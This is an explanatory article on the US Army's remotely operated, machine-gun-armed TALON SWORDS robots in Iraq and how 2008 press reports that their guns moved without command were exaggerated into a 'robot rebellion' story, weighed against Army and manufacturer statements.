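# The Armed TALON SWORDS Robots in Iraq and the Reports That Their Guns Moved Without Command

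## What SWORDS was and how it reached Iraq

In 2007 the US Army sent three small tracked robots called SWORDS to Iraq, each with a machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired from a distance. In April 2008 journalists reported that the Army had withdrawn them after a gun moved without an order from its operator. The manufacturer and Army officials disputed that account but admitted to earlier faults. The dispute depends partly on how the machine worked and what its testers already knew about it.

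### A bomb-disposal robot with a gun mount

SWORDS combined two existing products. The vehicle was a TALON IIIB, a tracked, remote-controlled robot made by Foster-Miller, an engineering company in Massachusetts. About 500 TALONs were in Iraq and Afghanistan by 2006, mostly for bomb disposal. The gun sat on top in a TRAP mount (Telepresent Rapid Aiming Platform), a motorised cradle made by Precision Remotes that lets a person aim from a distance. Sources expand the acronym SWORDS in several ways, most often starting with "Special Weapons Observation".

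The idea came from a deployed bomb-disposal unit that wanted to clear cave entrances of bombs and hidden fighters, according to *Lightweight Remotely Operated Weapon Systems* (Sebasto, 2005). Anthony Sebasto was a technology manager at Picatinny Arsenal, the New Jersey base where the Army develops guns and ammunition. Staff there built two demonstrators, which fired grenades and rockets, in little more than a month. Trials with an Army Stryker brigade, first at Fort Lewis and then in Kuwait, moved the design towards ordinary infantry weapons. Sebasto and Robert Quinn, who ran the TALON business at Foster-Miller, told the *Los Angeles Times* that arming the TALON had taken six months and about $2 million (*Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, 2005). Each robot cost around $200,000.

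The design kept changing. A year after Sebasto's figures, Charlie Dean of Foster-Miller and Michael Zecca, the Army's project officer, presented revised figures at a small-arms symposium, where they also planned a live-fire demonstration. The table compares the earlier figures with those in Dean and Zecca (2006), *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)*.

| | Sebasto, May 2005 | Dean and Zecca, May 2006 |
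|---|---|---|
| Weight | 180–190 lb without the control unit | about 200 lb |
| Gun traverse | 35° to each side | 30° to each side |
| Gun elevation | 22.5° down to 22.5° up | 15° down to 30° up |
| Control range in line of sight | 1,000 m | 400–800 m |
| Control range out of sight | not given | 100–200 m |
| Battery life | 3–6 hours | 2–4 hours |

Traverse is the arc through which the mount can turn the gun from side to side while the vehicle stands still. According to the 2006 figures, it was 60 degrees in total, enough to cover a width of about 115 metres at 100 metres away. The operator had to turn the whole robot to aim outside that arc. Dean and Zecca did not say whether a physical stop or the software set the limit.

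Sebasto counted five cameras and sights on the 2005 version. McConnell (2007), in *Telepresent Rapid Aiming Platform (TRAP)*, a Navy briefing on the mount, also listed five cameras: front and rear driving cameras, a weapon-sight camera, a wide-view camera, and one that could pan, tilt and zoom. The mount could hold anything from a shotgun to a heavy sniper rifle. The Army started with the M249, a light machine gun its infantry already carried, and left the heavier M240 for later safety tests.

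### From camera picture to trigger

The first use that Dean and Zecca described was guarding the edge of a base. The robot would stand 200 to 800 metres from its operator, who could normally see it. The operator controlled it from the operator control unit, a 30-pound portable console with two joysticks, a few buttons and a video screen. The screen showed pictures sent by radio from the robot's cameras, up to four at a time. When somebody came into view, the operator would stop the vehicle, turn the gun until the weapon sight covered the person, and decide whether the person was an enemy. In 2006 the operator also had to estimate the distance unaided because the robot had no rangefinder, which the testers recorded as a limit on accuracy.

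Shachtman (2007), in *First Armed Robots on Patrol in Iraq* for *Wired*, described a three-part arming sequence with physical and electronic safeties, which the operator had to complete in the proper order before the gun would fire. Once the gun was armed, the operator chose single shots or automatic fire and pressed a button. The radio carried the command to the robot, and the gun fired electrically. The first robots carried 200 rounds, according to Magnuson's *First armed ground robot readied for deployment* in the trade magazine *National Defense*. An M249 firing continuously at 750 rounds a minute would use them up in 16 seconds.

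A person drove, aimed and fired SWORDS from a distance, and no step in this sequence used software to find or choose a target. SWORDS was therefore a remote-controlled, or "teleoperated", weapon. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it.

In *Pandora's Box*, a Naval War College paper, Shay (2010) distinguished teleoperated from autonomous robots by what controls their moving parts. A robot is teleoperated if a person controls those parts over a communications link, and autonomous if its onboard computer controls them from sensor data without human intervention. Shay also included semi-autonomous robots, where a person directs the main activities and the computer handles some behaviour, such as stopping the vehicle just short of a wall.

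The same TRAP mount could also be used in a partly automated system. McConnell described an experimental counter-sniper vehicle whose software located the source of a shot and turned the mount towards it. A person then engaged the target by hand. McConnell listed no such feature for SWORDS.

A fault can also move a remote-controlled gun without any person or machine deciding to move it. Radio interference or a bad wiring connection could cause this. Such uncommanded movement of the gun or vehicle is a failure of the remote control. It does not make the machine an autonomous weapon or imply that the gun fires.

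### What the Army's tests found

Zecca told Magnuson's magazine that testing "has been a struggle". The aim was to ensure that the robot fired only when its user meant it to. The Army ran early tests in June 2004 and January 2005, including 100 hours of reliability testing, and then testing stopped while the engineers worked on the findings. Sebasto's list of open questions in May 2005 began with whether the weapon would be safe if the radio link failed or broke up, and how the operator would know. The engineers also still had to prove a feature that would prevent firing on the move, and to refine the handling of the lithium batteries. According to Sebasto's slides, the design needed modification before use in a war.

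A year later, Dean and Zecca reported that the robots had passed most of their tests. The Army required 300 hours of reliability; one robot reached 584 hours and another 527. The robots climbed slopes of up to 40% (about 22 degrees) lengthwise and stayed upright on side slopes of up to 20% (about 11 degrees). They withstood heat, cold, six inches of water, a three-foot drop and 400 hours of vibration testing. Rain interfered with driving until the engineers added lens shields. A small amount of dust got into the TRAP mount's wiring, but the robots still passed the dust test. The software passed its safety tests unit by unit and as a whole system.

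Soldiers at first had trouble aligning the sight and finding and tracking targets, but further training corrected this. They also took the robot through mock operations, including checkpoint duty, searches, urban fighting by day and night, and an engagement with an opposing force.

Radio was the robot's weak spot, and tests of electromagnetic interference revealed several problems, including loss of the video picture. Dean and Zecca added that there had been no safety issues at either of the two test centres. That may well be right, but their evidence is one line on a slide, and both men were responsible for getting the robot into service. They did not describe what the robot did during the interference. This is the most important detail, because the operator sees and steers the robot by radio.

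### Spinning robots and late commands

Two older faults had worried the Army. One was that the robots sometimes spun out of control, Shachtman reported, which was an annoyance during bomb disposal but much more serious with a loaded machine gun on board. The mount's 60-degree limit would offer little protection, because a spinning robot swings its gun through the full circle.

The other fault was that commands could take as long as eight seconds to reach the robot when the signal was weak. In that time, the robot would travel 56 feet at its top speed of seven feet per second. A delayed command to fire would be worse, because somebody else might have walked into the sights since the operator gave it.

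The engineers made the robot reject any delayed command. They also changed the firing command so that the operator knew when communications had degraded and had to follow a fixed sequence to arm and fire. They disabled firing on the move because the TRAP mount on SWORDS was not stabilised. It did not keep the gun aimed as the vehicle pitched and rolled, so a burst fired while driving could have gone well off target.

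Finally, they added a kill switch that let the operator cut the vehicle's power, even when the robot was farther away than soldiers would normally use it. Zecca told Shachtman, "So now we can kill the unit if it goes crazy."

Most of these changes governed firing. Dean and Zecca listed no separate lock on the motion of the mount or the tracks. If the gun or the vehicle moved without a command, firing still required the arming sequence, but an operator had to notice the movement in time and use the kill switch to stop it.

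The remaining risk was apparently real. Magnuson wrote almost a decade later, in the column *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, that one robot's chassis had moved on its own at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before deployment.

### Three years to Iraq

In 2004 the Army issued an operational needs statement, a formal request from the field that allowed the programme to move faster than normal procurement. Several forecasts of when the robots would deploy then proved wrong. Officials at an Army science conference in late 2004 expected soldiers to have armed robots early the next year. In January 2005 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that 18 would go to Iraq from March or April. A year later an Army sergeant from the Picatinny research centre told a military news service that they would probably go during 2006, according to DVIDS's *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now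 'Packs Heat'*. In May 2006 Dean and Zecca promised them to combat units that summer.

The Army approved SWORDS in June 2006, according to Electronic Design's *Battle Droids Roll Into Harm's Way*. In August 2007, Foster-Miller advertised it as the first armed robot to have both a safety confirmation and an urgent materiel release. A safety confirmation is a finding by the Army's test authority that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An urgent materiel release lets the Army send equipment to troops before full development is complete.

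Neither is a finding that a system is mature. Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, later said that the urgent request had sped up development but made the engineering less thorough, as Magnuson reported in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*. Even so, the deployment came three years after the needs statement.

Three robots with M249s went to the 3rd Infantry Division. Sources disagree about when, but June 2007 is the best-supported month. Shay gave that date, as did the roboticist Noel Sharkey in *Killing Made Easy*, a 2012 book chapter. On 12 June, Jones and Manole (2007), in *Arming Robotic Systems*, told an Army symposium that SWORDS was already watching and guarding facilities, but they did not name a country. Foster-Miller stated on 8 August that the robots were in Iraq. A release from its parent company QinetiQ, dated 11 September and carried in BATTLESPACE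 Updates' *QINETIQ WEAPONISES TALON* (2007), still described them as "being deployed", but it was promoting a trade-fair display and probably repeated older wording. The news digest Newser wrote in August that the robots had been in Iraq for months before anyone used them, but it was summarising Shachtman, whose report contains no such claim.

The Army wanted many more. Before deployment Zecca had spoken of up to 83 robots, and the urgent release covered 80 beyond the three that went. StrategyPage, in *Infantry* (2007), overstated their status by describing the 80 as on order, and added that the commander of the division's 3rd Brigade had asked for another twenty. An Army spokesman, whose statement appears in *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (Ward, 2007), said limited funding was holding up the 80 and that SWORDS was not yet a "program of record", the Army's term for a project with its own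 established place in the budget. According to Magnuson's later column, the extra robots were never built.

Shachtman called the three robots the first in any war zone to carry guns. Others shortened this to the first armed ground robots, but Sharkey recounts that one American unit had already put Claymore mines on MARCbots, small wheeled robots with a camera on a stalk for looking under cars. The soldiers drove them into alleys to look for insurgents waiting in ambush, and killed those they found by setting off the mine, which sprays steel balls in one direction. This was improvised and unofficial, whereas the Army had developed, tested and approved SWORDS as a weapon.

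When Shachtman's report appeared on 2 August 2007, the three robots had not fired a shot in Iraq. Zecca, by then the programme manager, had more robots ready but no money to send them. He told Shachtman that firing would be "happening soon", and he thought the Army's priorities would change once the robots got into firefights.

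## What was reported in April 2008 and how the Army and the maker replied

In April 2008, about ten months after the robots reached Iraq, Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, gave a keynote talk at RoboBusiness, an industry conference in Pittsburgh. Afterward, an audience member asked what had happened to SWORDS, and Fahey's short answer started the dispute. *Popular Mechanics* and *National Defense* each reported what he told the conference, but their accounts differ on important points.

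### One paragraph in *Popular Mechanics*

*Popular Mechanics* published its account online on 9 April, according to Strange Horizons, a science-fiction magazine that looked into the affair later that year. The article, Erik Sofge's *Non answer on armed robot pullout from Iraq reveals fragile bot industry* (2008), was mostly about the weak state of the robot business. Sofge described a sparse exhibition hall and a speech by the head of iRobot, the conference's biggest sponsor. He used SWORDS as an example of how little it took to end a robot project.

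Sofge called Fahey's answer vague and quoted him directly only twice. Fahey's understanding was that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move." He also said that once you have done something "really bad", "it can take 10 or 20 years to try it again." Sofge reported, in his own words, that the robots had never opened fire when they were not supposed to, that nobody was hurt, and that Fahey expected the Army to deploy another armed ground robot within the year.

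The rest was Sofge's interpretation. Before reporting Fahey's answer, he told readers that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost immediately and never given a specific reason, so Fahey's remark looked like the missing explanation. Sofge then restated the remark, writing that SWORDS had "swung around in the wrong direction, and the plug got pulled fast." Fahey's quoted words don't give a direction, place the movement in Iraq or connect it with a withdrawal. They would fit a mount that moved a degree or two sideways in a workshop equally well.

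Sofge introduced the second quotation, about 10 or 20 years, by writing that no humans were hurt, "but as Fahey pointed out". That placement would naturally lead a reader to conclude that the gun's movement was the "really bad" thing and that the long wait had begun. The forecast a few sentences later of another armed robot within the year is hard to reconcile with that reading.

Sofge complained of a double standard that left robots no margin for error. He thought the Army had dropped a robot because it made people nervous, even though it had hurt nobody. Meanwhile the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, was in active service although 30 people had died in its test flights.

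### How the gun came to point at American soldiers

Two days later, The Register, a British technology news site with a taste for mockery, published *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades*. The article credited Fahey with describing "chilling incidents" in which the robot had swivelled round and apparently tried to aim its machine gun at its human comrades. Sofge had reported nothing of the kind. The Register had turned one remark into several incidents and added American soldiers as the apparent target. It also wrote that Fahey had been speaking to *Popular Mechanics*, when he had been answering a question from the audience.

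Much of the piece was plainly a joke, including its claim that alert troops had put down a droid mutiny, possibly with help from "more trustworthy airborne kill machines". But it put Fahey's real words next to the invented target, and a reader who had not seen Sofge's article could not tell which was real. The Register kept Fahey's forecast of a new robot within a year and guessed that this would be MAARS, Foster-Miller's upgraded SWORDS, which had a heavier machine gun and improved safety features.

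On 12 April opencity, a user of the technology forum Slashdot, shared two sentences from The Register's story in an item titled *Robot Rebellion Quelled in Iraq*. Slashdot filed the item under humour, and it drew 317 comments.

Gizmodo's *Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters in Iraq, Army Pulls Plug* drew on Sofge's article and reached much the same conclusion. Gizmodo said Fahey's remark meant that the gun had pointed somewhere it was not supposed to, "like at friendlies" (military slang for one's own side). This was a guess at what a stray gun might point at, but the same sentence gave it as the reason for a recall from the field.

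Gizmodo also treated the 10 or 20 years as a penalty the Army had already imposed. It reported in its headline that the Army had pulled the plug for that long, and added in the text that the incident might have ended the programme. It did not mention the new robot that Fahey expected within the year. The earlier of two posts on Engadget's *FosterMiller* page similarly reported that the robots were on their way home because the Army could not stop the gun from moving when it should not.

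### The same talk in *National Defense*

Magnuson's article included both Fahey's remarks and a complaint from Robert Quinn of Foster-Miller that the Army was keeping the robots in fixed positions. In this account, Fahey said technical concerns had halted the use of SWORDS. He said the turret had moved without a command and, although the gun had never fired on its own, "everybody lost confidence in it". He blamed the robot's hurried development to meet an urgent request from the field.

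Both magazines reported that the gun moved without a command and did not fire. Sofge wrote that the Army removed the robots from the battlefield, whereas Magnuson wrote that they were still in Iraq but that the Army would not use them as planned. Magnuson's article does not mention a gun swinging in the wrong direction. Sofge attributed the Army's decision to nerves, while Fahey, in Magnuson's article, gave an engineering reason for the loss of confidence. Neither journalist gave a date or place for the movement. Magnuson wrote that the turret moved, but in a column almost a decade later he wrote that the chassis did.

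The accounts differ most over the 10 or 20 years. According to Magnuson, Fahey was explaining why this system working properly was crucial for the future of armed ground robots. Fahey said that if something went wrong, it might keep the Army "from fielding an armed robot for about 10 to 20 years".

Both magazines then have Fahey say "once you've done something that's really bad", but they finish the sentence differently. In Sofge's version, it can take 10 or 20 years to try again. In Magnuson's, the damage is almost impossible to overcome, and Fahey gives this as the reason for his warning. The "if" places the disaster in the future, so Fahey could believe that the gun had moved on its own and still expect another armed robot soon, because in his view nothing "really bad" had happened yet.

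### "SWORD is still deployed"

Within days, Fahey and Foster-Miller both answered the withdrawal story through Danger Room, *Wired*'s military blog. Fahey wrote in an email that "SWORD is still deployed" and that the Army was still learning from it and would "continue to expand the use of armed robots". Engadget quoted both statements in its second post, which corrected the first. The statements contradict the reported withdrawal, but they neither repeat nor retract what Fahey had said about the gun.

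Foster-Miller's spokeswoman, Cynthia Black, went further and called the story "an urban legend". But she acknowledged that SWORDS had made three uncommanded movements, each with a known cause, according to Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*.

A loose wire caused the first case, and Foster-Miller added redundant circuits so that a second path carries the signal if the first one breaks. In the second case a solder joint broke, so the company soldered the connections twice. Solder is metal that is melted to fix a wire in place and carry current across the join. Either fault can make a connection come and go as the vehicle shakes, and a control circuit may respond to the interrupted signal by moving a motor. Neither Gizmodo nor Strange Horizons recorded whether these two faults had moved the gun or the vehicle.

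A commenter called "myke" on Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor* thought redundant wiring made sense but objected to the second remedy, arguing that soldering a joint again would, if anything, make it less reliable. The objection applies only if "double-soldered" meant soldering the same joint twice. If the company instead added a second joint, it would have worked much like the spare circuits.

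In the third case, a motor in the vehicle stopped while the robot was on a hill, and the robot slid backwards down it. Gizmodo wrote that the motor had burnt out. According to Strange Horizons, which drew on a media release from Foster-Miller, the motor had shut down to prevent overheating. Unlike a burnout, a protective shutdown is something the designers intended, but it also removed the force that was holding the robot on the slope.

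Accounts of the remedy also differ. Gizmodo wrote that little could be done about the third problem, but according to the release, the company had resolved all three causes and taken measures to keep them from recurring. Engadget reported that each incident had led to further safety measures, now in place on the robot.

Black's main point was that all three movements happened before the robot's safety certification in 2006, and therefore before it went to Iraq. By her account, testers found the kind of faults that testing is meant to find, and engineers dealt with them before the Army approved the robot.

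The company was more emphatic in its media release, stating that there had been "no instances of uncommanded or unexpected movements by SWORDS during this period", in Iraq or anywhere else. It said it had "expected, identified and addressed" three minor movement issues during testing in the United States, when the robot was being developed "a few years ago". It added that any later remarks about setbacks to the robotics industry had been "hypothetical" and that no SWORDS incident had prompted them, because there had been none. The company thus took the remark about 10 or 20 years as a warning, as Magnuson had reported it. Strange Horizons reported that Foster-Miller soon afterwards took down almost everything about SWORDS from its website and put up the statement in large bold letters.

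Gizmodo accepted the correction. It noted that Foster-Miller was defending its own product, but took Fahey's email as support from someone outside the company. It also pointed out that the robot could turn its gun on American soldiers and fire only after a long run of malfunctions.

### *Popular Mechanics* explains its story

By 16 April, *Popular Mechanics* had published a long update. Four days later, the blogger opswarfare (2008) copied much of its clarification into *Is it really an issue of "being taken out of context?"* and set it beside the paragraph that had started the affair.

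The magazine explained that it had not interviewed Fahey. QinetiQ and Foster-Miller had refused all its requests for interviews about why SWORDS had never fired at an enemy, so it considered his answer at the conference worth printing. Fahey did not say when the movement he mentioned happened, so it could have been before the robots went to Iraq or after they arrived.

*Popular Mechanics* also changed its reading of the second quotation. It had taken Fahey to mean that there had been a blunder with SWORDS that would take 10 or 20 years to live down. The magazine now wrote that he was "trying to express the exact opposite", and that the Army wanted to avoid an accident that could set military robotics back by a decade or more. On this point the clarification agrees with Magnuson and Foster-Miller.

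The magazine acknowledged that it had used the words "yanked" and "pulled off the battlefield" to describe the withdrawal. It said it had meant the item as a minor update on a continuing story and had not gone back over the programme's history. Bloggers looking for firmer news then picked up those sentences, it said, and the story "took on a mutated life all its own". The passage that opswarfare copied contains no correction of Sofge's line about the robot swinging in the wrong direction.

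opswarfare was not persuaded that the bloggers were to blame, and thought the clarification showed how misleading the first paragraph had been. The anonymous reader who brought the update to Slashdot took the magazine's side and put the rumour down to sensationalism in the blogosphere. That item drew 105 comments, a third as many as the robot rebellion.

Other sites interpreted the same update differently. Gizmodo reported that the robots were working well, were still in Iraq and posed no threat to their operators. Engadget noted that although the Army had not officially pulled the robots out, they did not seem to be seeing any action.

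*Popular Mechanics* ended on a sceptical note. It wrote that others had used its story to create a "false online rumor", but that the Army's robotics office had admitted to unresolved "technical issues" in a statement to the magazine, and it was still unclear what these were. The magazine expected the rumours to continue until somebody explained why SWORDS had lost its funding and what the three robots were doing in Iraq.

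## Where the accounts conflict and what the evidence supports

Official records could settle most of these disagreements, but no incident report or unit log from Iraq appears to be public. Dean and Zecca said in 2006 that an Army test report on the robot's capabilities and limitations would include the results of the soldiers' trials, but that report does not appear to be public either. Shay, an Army lieutenant colonel, wrote in 2010 that the Army had never publicly stated exactly what happened, and she had to take the fullest official account from the *Popular Mechanics* website. The remaining evidence is mostly what officials and company staff told journalists.

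### Whether the Army withdrew the robots

Shay quoted a written statement by Duane Gotvald, second-in-command at the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, which manages ground robots for the Army and the Marines. Gotvald wrote that SWORDS was "in theater", meaning Iraq, and that the 3rd Infantry Division had used the three robots for surveillance and guard duty, but that nobody had yet used the machine gun in combat. He described SWORDS as a concept still in development, with some technical issues remaining and no current funding.

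Robert Quinn of Foster-Miller told Magnuson that the robots on guard duty stood behind sandbags in fixed positions because senior Army leaders were not comfortable sending them on combat missions. If a mobile weapon could not move, Quinn asked, why not just put the gun on a tripod? He wanted the Army to buy and use his robots, but he gained nothing by inventing a restriction that made them look useless.

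The restriction ruled out much of the robot's intended use. Even the base-guard duty Dean and Zecca had described included a roving patrol every few hours, and in their other scenarios the robot scouted alleys and cleared ground-floor rooms.

The restriction to fixed positions also seems to have started early. According to *Gun-toting robots*, a short item in *National Defense*, soldiers had orders to keep the robots in fixed positions as soon as the robots arrived. This fits the briefing of 12 June 2007, in which Jones and Manole described SWORDS as already guarding facilities. Sofge wrote that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield "almost immediately", which is about right for the timing of the restriction but not for a withdrawal.

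A later *Popular Mechanics* feature, *America's Robot Army*, came closer. It reported an Army announcement that SWORDS would not get the chance to see combat. Even that goes further than Gotvald's statement, which did not rule out combat later. A 2016 Defense One article, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, still repeated the older account that the robots left the battlefield because the gun moved. A 2016 post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, *I Sing of MAARS and a Robot*, discussed that article but followed Quinn, and said only that the robots never went on patrol.

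The date the robots left Iraq is harder to find. Holland Michel and Gettinger (2016), in *The Drone Revolution Revisited*, listed SWORDS as "Developmental/Deployed" in 2009 and "Replaced" in 2016, but those labels describe the status of military programmes, not the location of particular machines. In February 2009 the U.S. Army War College (2009) announced that it would demonstrate a TALON SWORDS on its own grounds. Gotvald had written that the Army had built only three, and all three had gone to Iraq, so one had apparently returned.

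That inference fails because Gotvald's count was probably wrong. Dean and Zecca reported test hours for robots numbered 3 and 4, and Zecca told Shachtman in 2007 that he had more ready to send. So the War College could have borrowed a robot that never left the United States.

The evidence does not support the report that the robots were withdrawn, and two Army officials contradicted it in writing. It is established that the robots were confined to fixed positions, but the date they left Iraq is unknown.

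### The gun or the chassis

Fahey said the gun moved, but Magnuson later wrote in a column that the chassis moved, at the demonstration for senior officers. The difference matters because the two faults endanger different people.

If the robots sent to Iraq in 2007 still had the limits given in the 2006 specification, a fault in the mount could have swept the gun only through its 60-degree arc while the tracks stood still. Such a fault could not have pointed the gun at an operator standing behind the vehicle or at anyone beside it.

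People in front had much less protection. At 100 metres from the gun, the ends of its 60-degree arc were 100 metres apart, and anyone between them could be in the line of fire. A drift of one degree moves the point of aim by about 1.7 metres at that distance, enough to shift it from one person to the next.

A fault in the chassis removes that limit, because the gun turns with the vehicle. The two accounts may therefore describe the same event. Someone who saw the vehicle turn could honestly say that the gun had moved, and Fahey was passing on his understanding and did not say he had seen it happen.

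Other details also give reason to suspect the chassis. The robots had a history of spinning out of control. Strange Horizons reported, without giving a source for the comparison, that the TRAP mount used encrypted commands and an authentication sequence, while the TALON underneath was simpler and might move erratically in response to radio noise. According to Magnuson's column, sandbags weighed down the chassis in Iraq. Sandbags would be a sensible precaution if the tracks might start by themselves, since an order not to drive the robots would not prevent that.

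But Quinn said the robots were *behind* sandbags, which could have been cover from enemy fire. Pinning the vehicle to face outwards would also have been a reasonable response to a gun mount that moved without command, because it would have kept the gun's arc away from the base. And Magnuson introduced the demonstration as "the story", without naming a witness.

SWORDS did make uncommanded movements, as the manufacturer admitted to three. It is not known which part of the robot moved in the incident Fahey had in mind.

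### When and where the movement happened

Cynthia Black of Foster-Miller placed all three admitted cases before the 2006 safety certification. Magnuson wrote in a column that the demonstration took place shortly before deployment, which was in June 2007. If that timing is taken literally, a robot moved without a command many months after the certification, and the manufacturer's list is incomplete.

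The dates may not be that firm. Magnuson's earlier article, *Efforts to Field New Kinds of Ground Robots Have Had Little Success* (2010), dated the Army's attempt to field the robots to 2006 and said they had shown "involuntary movements" in tests. Deployment seemed close for much of that year, so a demonstration that people remembered as coming just before deployment could have taken place in the spring of 2006, before the certification. Dean and Zecca had scheduled a live-fire demonstration for 18 May of that year, although nothing connects it with the incident. It is unknown whether the manufacturer left out a case.

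No named source places an uncommanded movement in Iraq, and Fahey's remark left the question open. The early restriction suggests that the movements happened in the United States. *Gun-toting robots* lists involuntary movements among the reasons cited for the restriction, and if soldiers had to fix the robots in place on arrival, the movements must have come first. The movement Fahey described therefore probably happened before deployment. The evidence does not support an uncommanded movement in Iraq, though nobody outside the Army can rule one out without unit records.

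Black described the third case on the manufacturer's list in Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008). Testers left the robot running on a 45-degree hill for two and a half hours before it shut off its overheating motor, so Gizmodo's report of a burnt-out motor was probably wrong.

A 45-degree hill has a grade of 100%, meaning that it rises one metre for every metre forward. The Army's slope test had gone up to 40%. The force pulling a vehicle down a slope is its weight multiplied by the sine of the angle:

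| Slope | Angle | Downhill pull on a 200 lb robot |
|---|---|---|
| 40% grade, passed in testing | about 22° | 74 lb |
| 45% grade | about 24° | 82 lb |
| 45 degrees, as Black described it | 45° | 141 lb |

By Black's figures, the motor had to hold nearly twice the load of the Army's slope test for hours at a time, so the slide looks like the result of a very harsh trial rather than a defect that soldiers would often meet. The middle row allows for the possibility that Black meant a 45% grade, since people easily confuse degrees with per cent. If she did, the load was only about a tenth higher than in the test that the robot passed, and the failure is harder to excuse. Danger Room printed degrees, and nobody seems to have asked Black which she meant.

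On either reading, the robot slid once its motor stopped. The kill switch also cut the vehicle's power, so an operator who used it to stop a malfunctioning robot on a steep slope might have sent the robot and its loaded machine gun sliding downhill, unless the engineers had added a brake, which Black did not mention.

### Whether a gun pointed at American soldiers

The Register attributed this claim to Fahey, but neither magazine that covered his talk reported that he said it. Gizmodo's *Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters* credited two sources, *Popular Mechanics* and Danger Room. Danger Room had only linked to the *Popular Mechanics* article, so both credits trace back to one paragraph by Sofge, which does not mention soldiers.

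The demonstration Magnuson described is the closest thing to independent support, since American officers were watching when the chassis moved. He wrote that the movement made them nervous, but did not say which way the robot turned, where the officers stood or whether the gun was loaded. In his 2010 article, he was describing commanders' worries when he wrote that the movements "may have sent a bullet flying in the wrong direction". Fahey had said that the gun never fired on its own.

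A turning chassis could have swung the gun towards people nearby, but no one has produced a witness, official or document to support the claim that this happened.

### Why the robots stood still

Quinn attributed the fixed positions to the safety worry and to the Army's lack of tactics, techniques or procedures for armed ground robots. Soldiers could develop these only by training with an adequate number of robots, and the Army had three. Quinn called it a "chicken or the egg" situation.

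*Gun-toting robots* also reports tactical objections unrelated to malfunctions. Critics said that a child could disable the robot with a baseball bat or throw a blanket over it, and that insurgents might load it onto a truck and drive away. In Magnuson's 2010 article, Don Sando, who was responsible for developing new capabilities at Fort Benning, asked what the operator should do if a six-year-old puts a rubbish bag over the robot. Shooting the child is out of the question, so the gun does not protect the robot in that case. Quinn dismissed such scenarios as "what-if-itis" among senior officers and said that young soldiers understood the value of the machines.

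A robot parked behind sandbags near American troops is much harder to blind or steal. The Army could have had good reason to keep SWORDS still even if the robots had never moved without a command, so the restriction alone proves little about the fault.

Gotvald's unspecified "technical issues" could have been another reason. Strange Horizons suggested that the radio link might have been at fault, because American convoys in Iraq carried jammers to stop insurgents from setting off roadside bombs by radio. The magazine also cited a 2007 trial of search-and-rescue robots for the Department of Homeland Security, in which radio interference had "serious-to-catastrophic" effects on ten of the fourteen machines. A TALON took part, but the organisers did not disclose which robots were affected. The theory fits the weaknesses that testers had already found in SWORDS, but it remains a guess, and the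 technical issues are unknown.

It is also unclear who gave the order. Quinn blamed senior Army leadership, *National Defense*'s *Failure To Field The Right Robots Costs Lives* (2009) attributed it to senior officers, and Magnuson's later column attributed it to the battlefield commander, all without giving a name. Not everyone distrusted the robots. StrategyPage's *The Cylons Among Us* (2007) reported, without giving a source, that the 3rd Brigade commander had requested twenty more. Lieutenant General Rick Lynch, who had led the 3rd Infantry Division in Iraq according to *Popular Science* (2009), told *National Defense* that he disagreed that armed ground robots were unready for battle.

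It is established that safety fears kept the robots still, because both Quinn, who objected to the restriction, and Fahey, who defended the Army's caution, said so. Uncommanded movement probably caused part of that fear, since Fahey directly linked the two. A lack of tactics probably contributed, but the evidence for it comes mainly from a man who wanted the Army to buy more robots.

### The 80 robots that the Army never bought

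Foster-Miller's media release, as reported by Strange Horizons, was wrong to say that the military had never planned to buy more than three of the robots. Zecca had told Magnuson of plans for up to 83, and the Army authorised the other 80.

Funding was short well before anyone reported a gun moving without command. In the summer of 2007, both Zecca and Lieutenant Colonel William Wiggins, the Army spokesman whom Ward quoted, blamed a lack of funds. Zecca added that the robots were not yet a priority for the Army, and Wiggins said that two Army offices had started on an agreement to speed up the creation of a funded programme. Eight months later, according to Magnuson's 2008 report, the Army's acquisition office still had not sought funding to fill the order.

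Both men spoke too early to have been covering for the April 2008 story. But "no money" is a weaker explanation than it seems. At about $200,000 each, 80 robots would have cost $16 million. Strange Horizons put the cost of Future Combat Systems, the Army's modernisation programme at the time, at $127 billion, nearly 8,000 times as much. The Army could probably have found the money if it had badly wanted the robots, and Zecca's remark about priorities supports this.

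Lost trust in the robots may explain the low priority. According to Magnuson's column, they went to Iraq "under a cloud of mistrust", so doubts about them could have influenced the budget as well as the decision to place them behind sandbags. No public document shows that they did.

A better robot, MAARS, was also on the way. Brookings' *Wired for War*, an excerpt from military analyst Peter Singer's book, describes MAARS, which also had grenade launchers, as the replacement for SWORDS. *Popular Mechanics* added that operators could program no-fire zones into it to keep it from shooting at their own side. Strange Horizons reported that the first one shipped to Iraq for testing in June 2008. A large order for SWORDS would have made little sense by then, but the order had already gone unfunded for two budget years.

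Demand for armed robots then faded. In 2010 Sando said no requirement for them was forthcoming, and Brigadier General Lee Miller, who handled urgent equipment requests for the Marine Corps, said none had come in from the field.

The Army is known to have authorised the missing 80 robots but not funded them, which is the immediate reason they are missing. Distrust of the robot was probably part of why nobody pushed for the money, but it is unknown how much this mattered compared with tight budgets, the lack of tactics for using the robot and the arrival of MAARS.

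## How the episode is used in arguments about autonomous weapons

SWORDS was part of the debate about autonomous weapons eight months before anyone reported that its guns had moved without command. In August 2007 Noel Sharkey wrote in *The Guardian* that sending the first armed robots to Iraq was "the latest step on a dangerous path" towards a world where robots decide whom to kill. The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007) reproduces the core of the article.

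### A step towards machines that decide to kill

Sharkey argued that fully autonomous robots were a high priority for the American military, and that armies were about to hand life-and-death decisions to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". He feared that falling prices would start an arms race, and called for international law before it was too late. His argument is about what would follow SWORDS, so it doesn't depend on whether a gun ever moved by itself.

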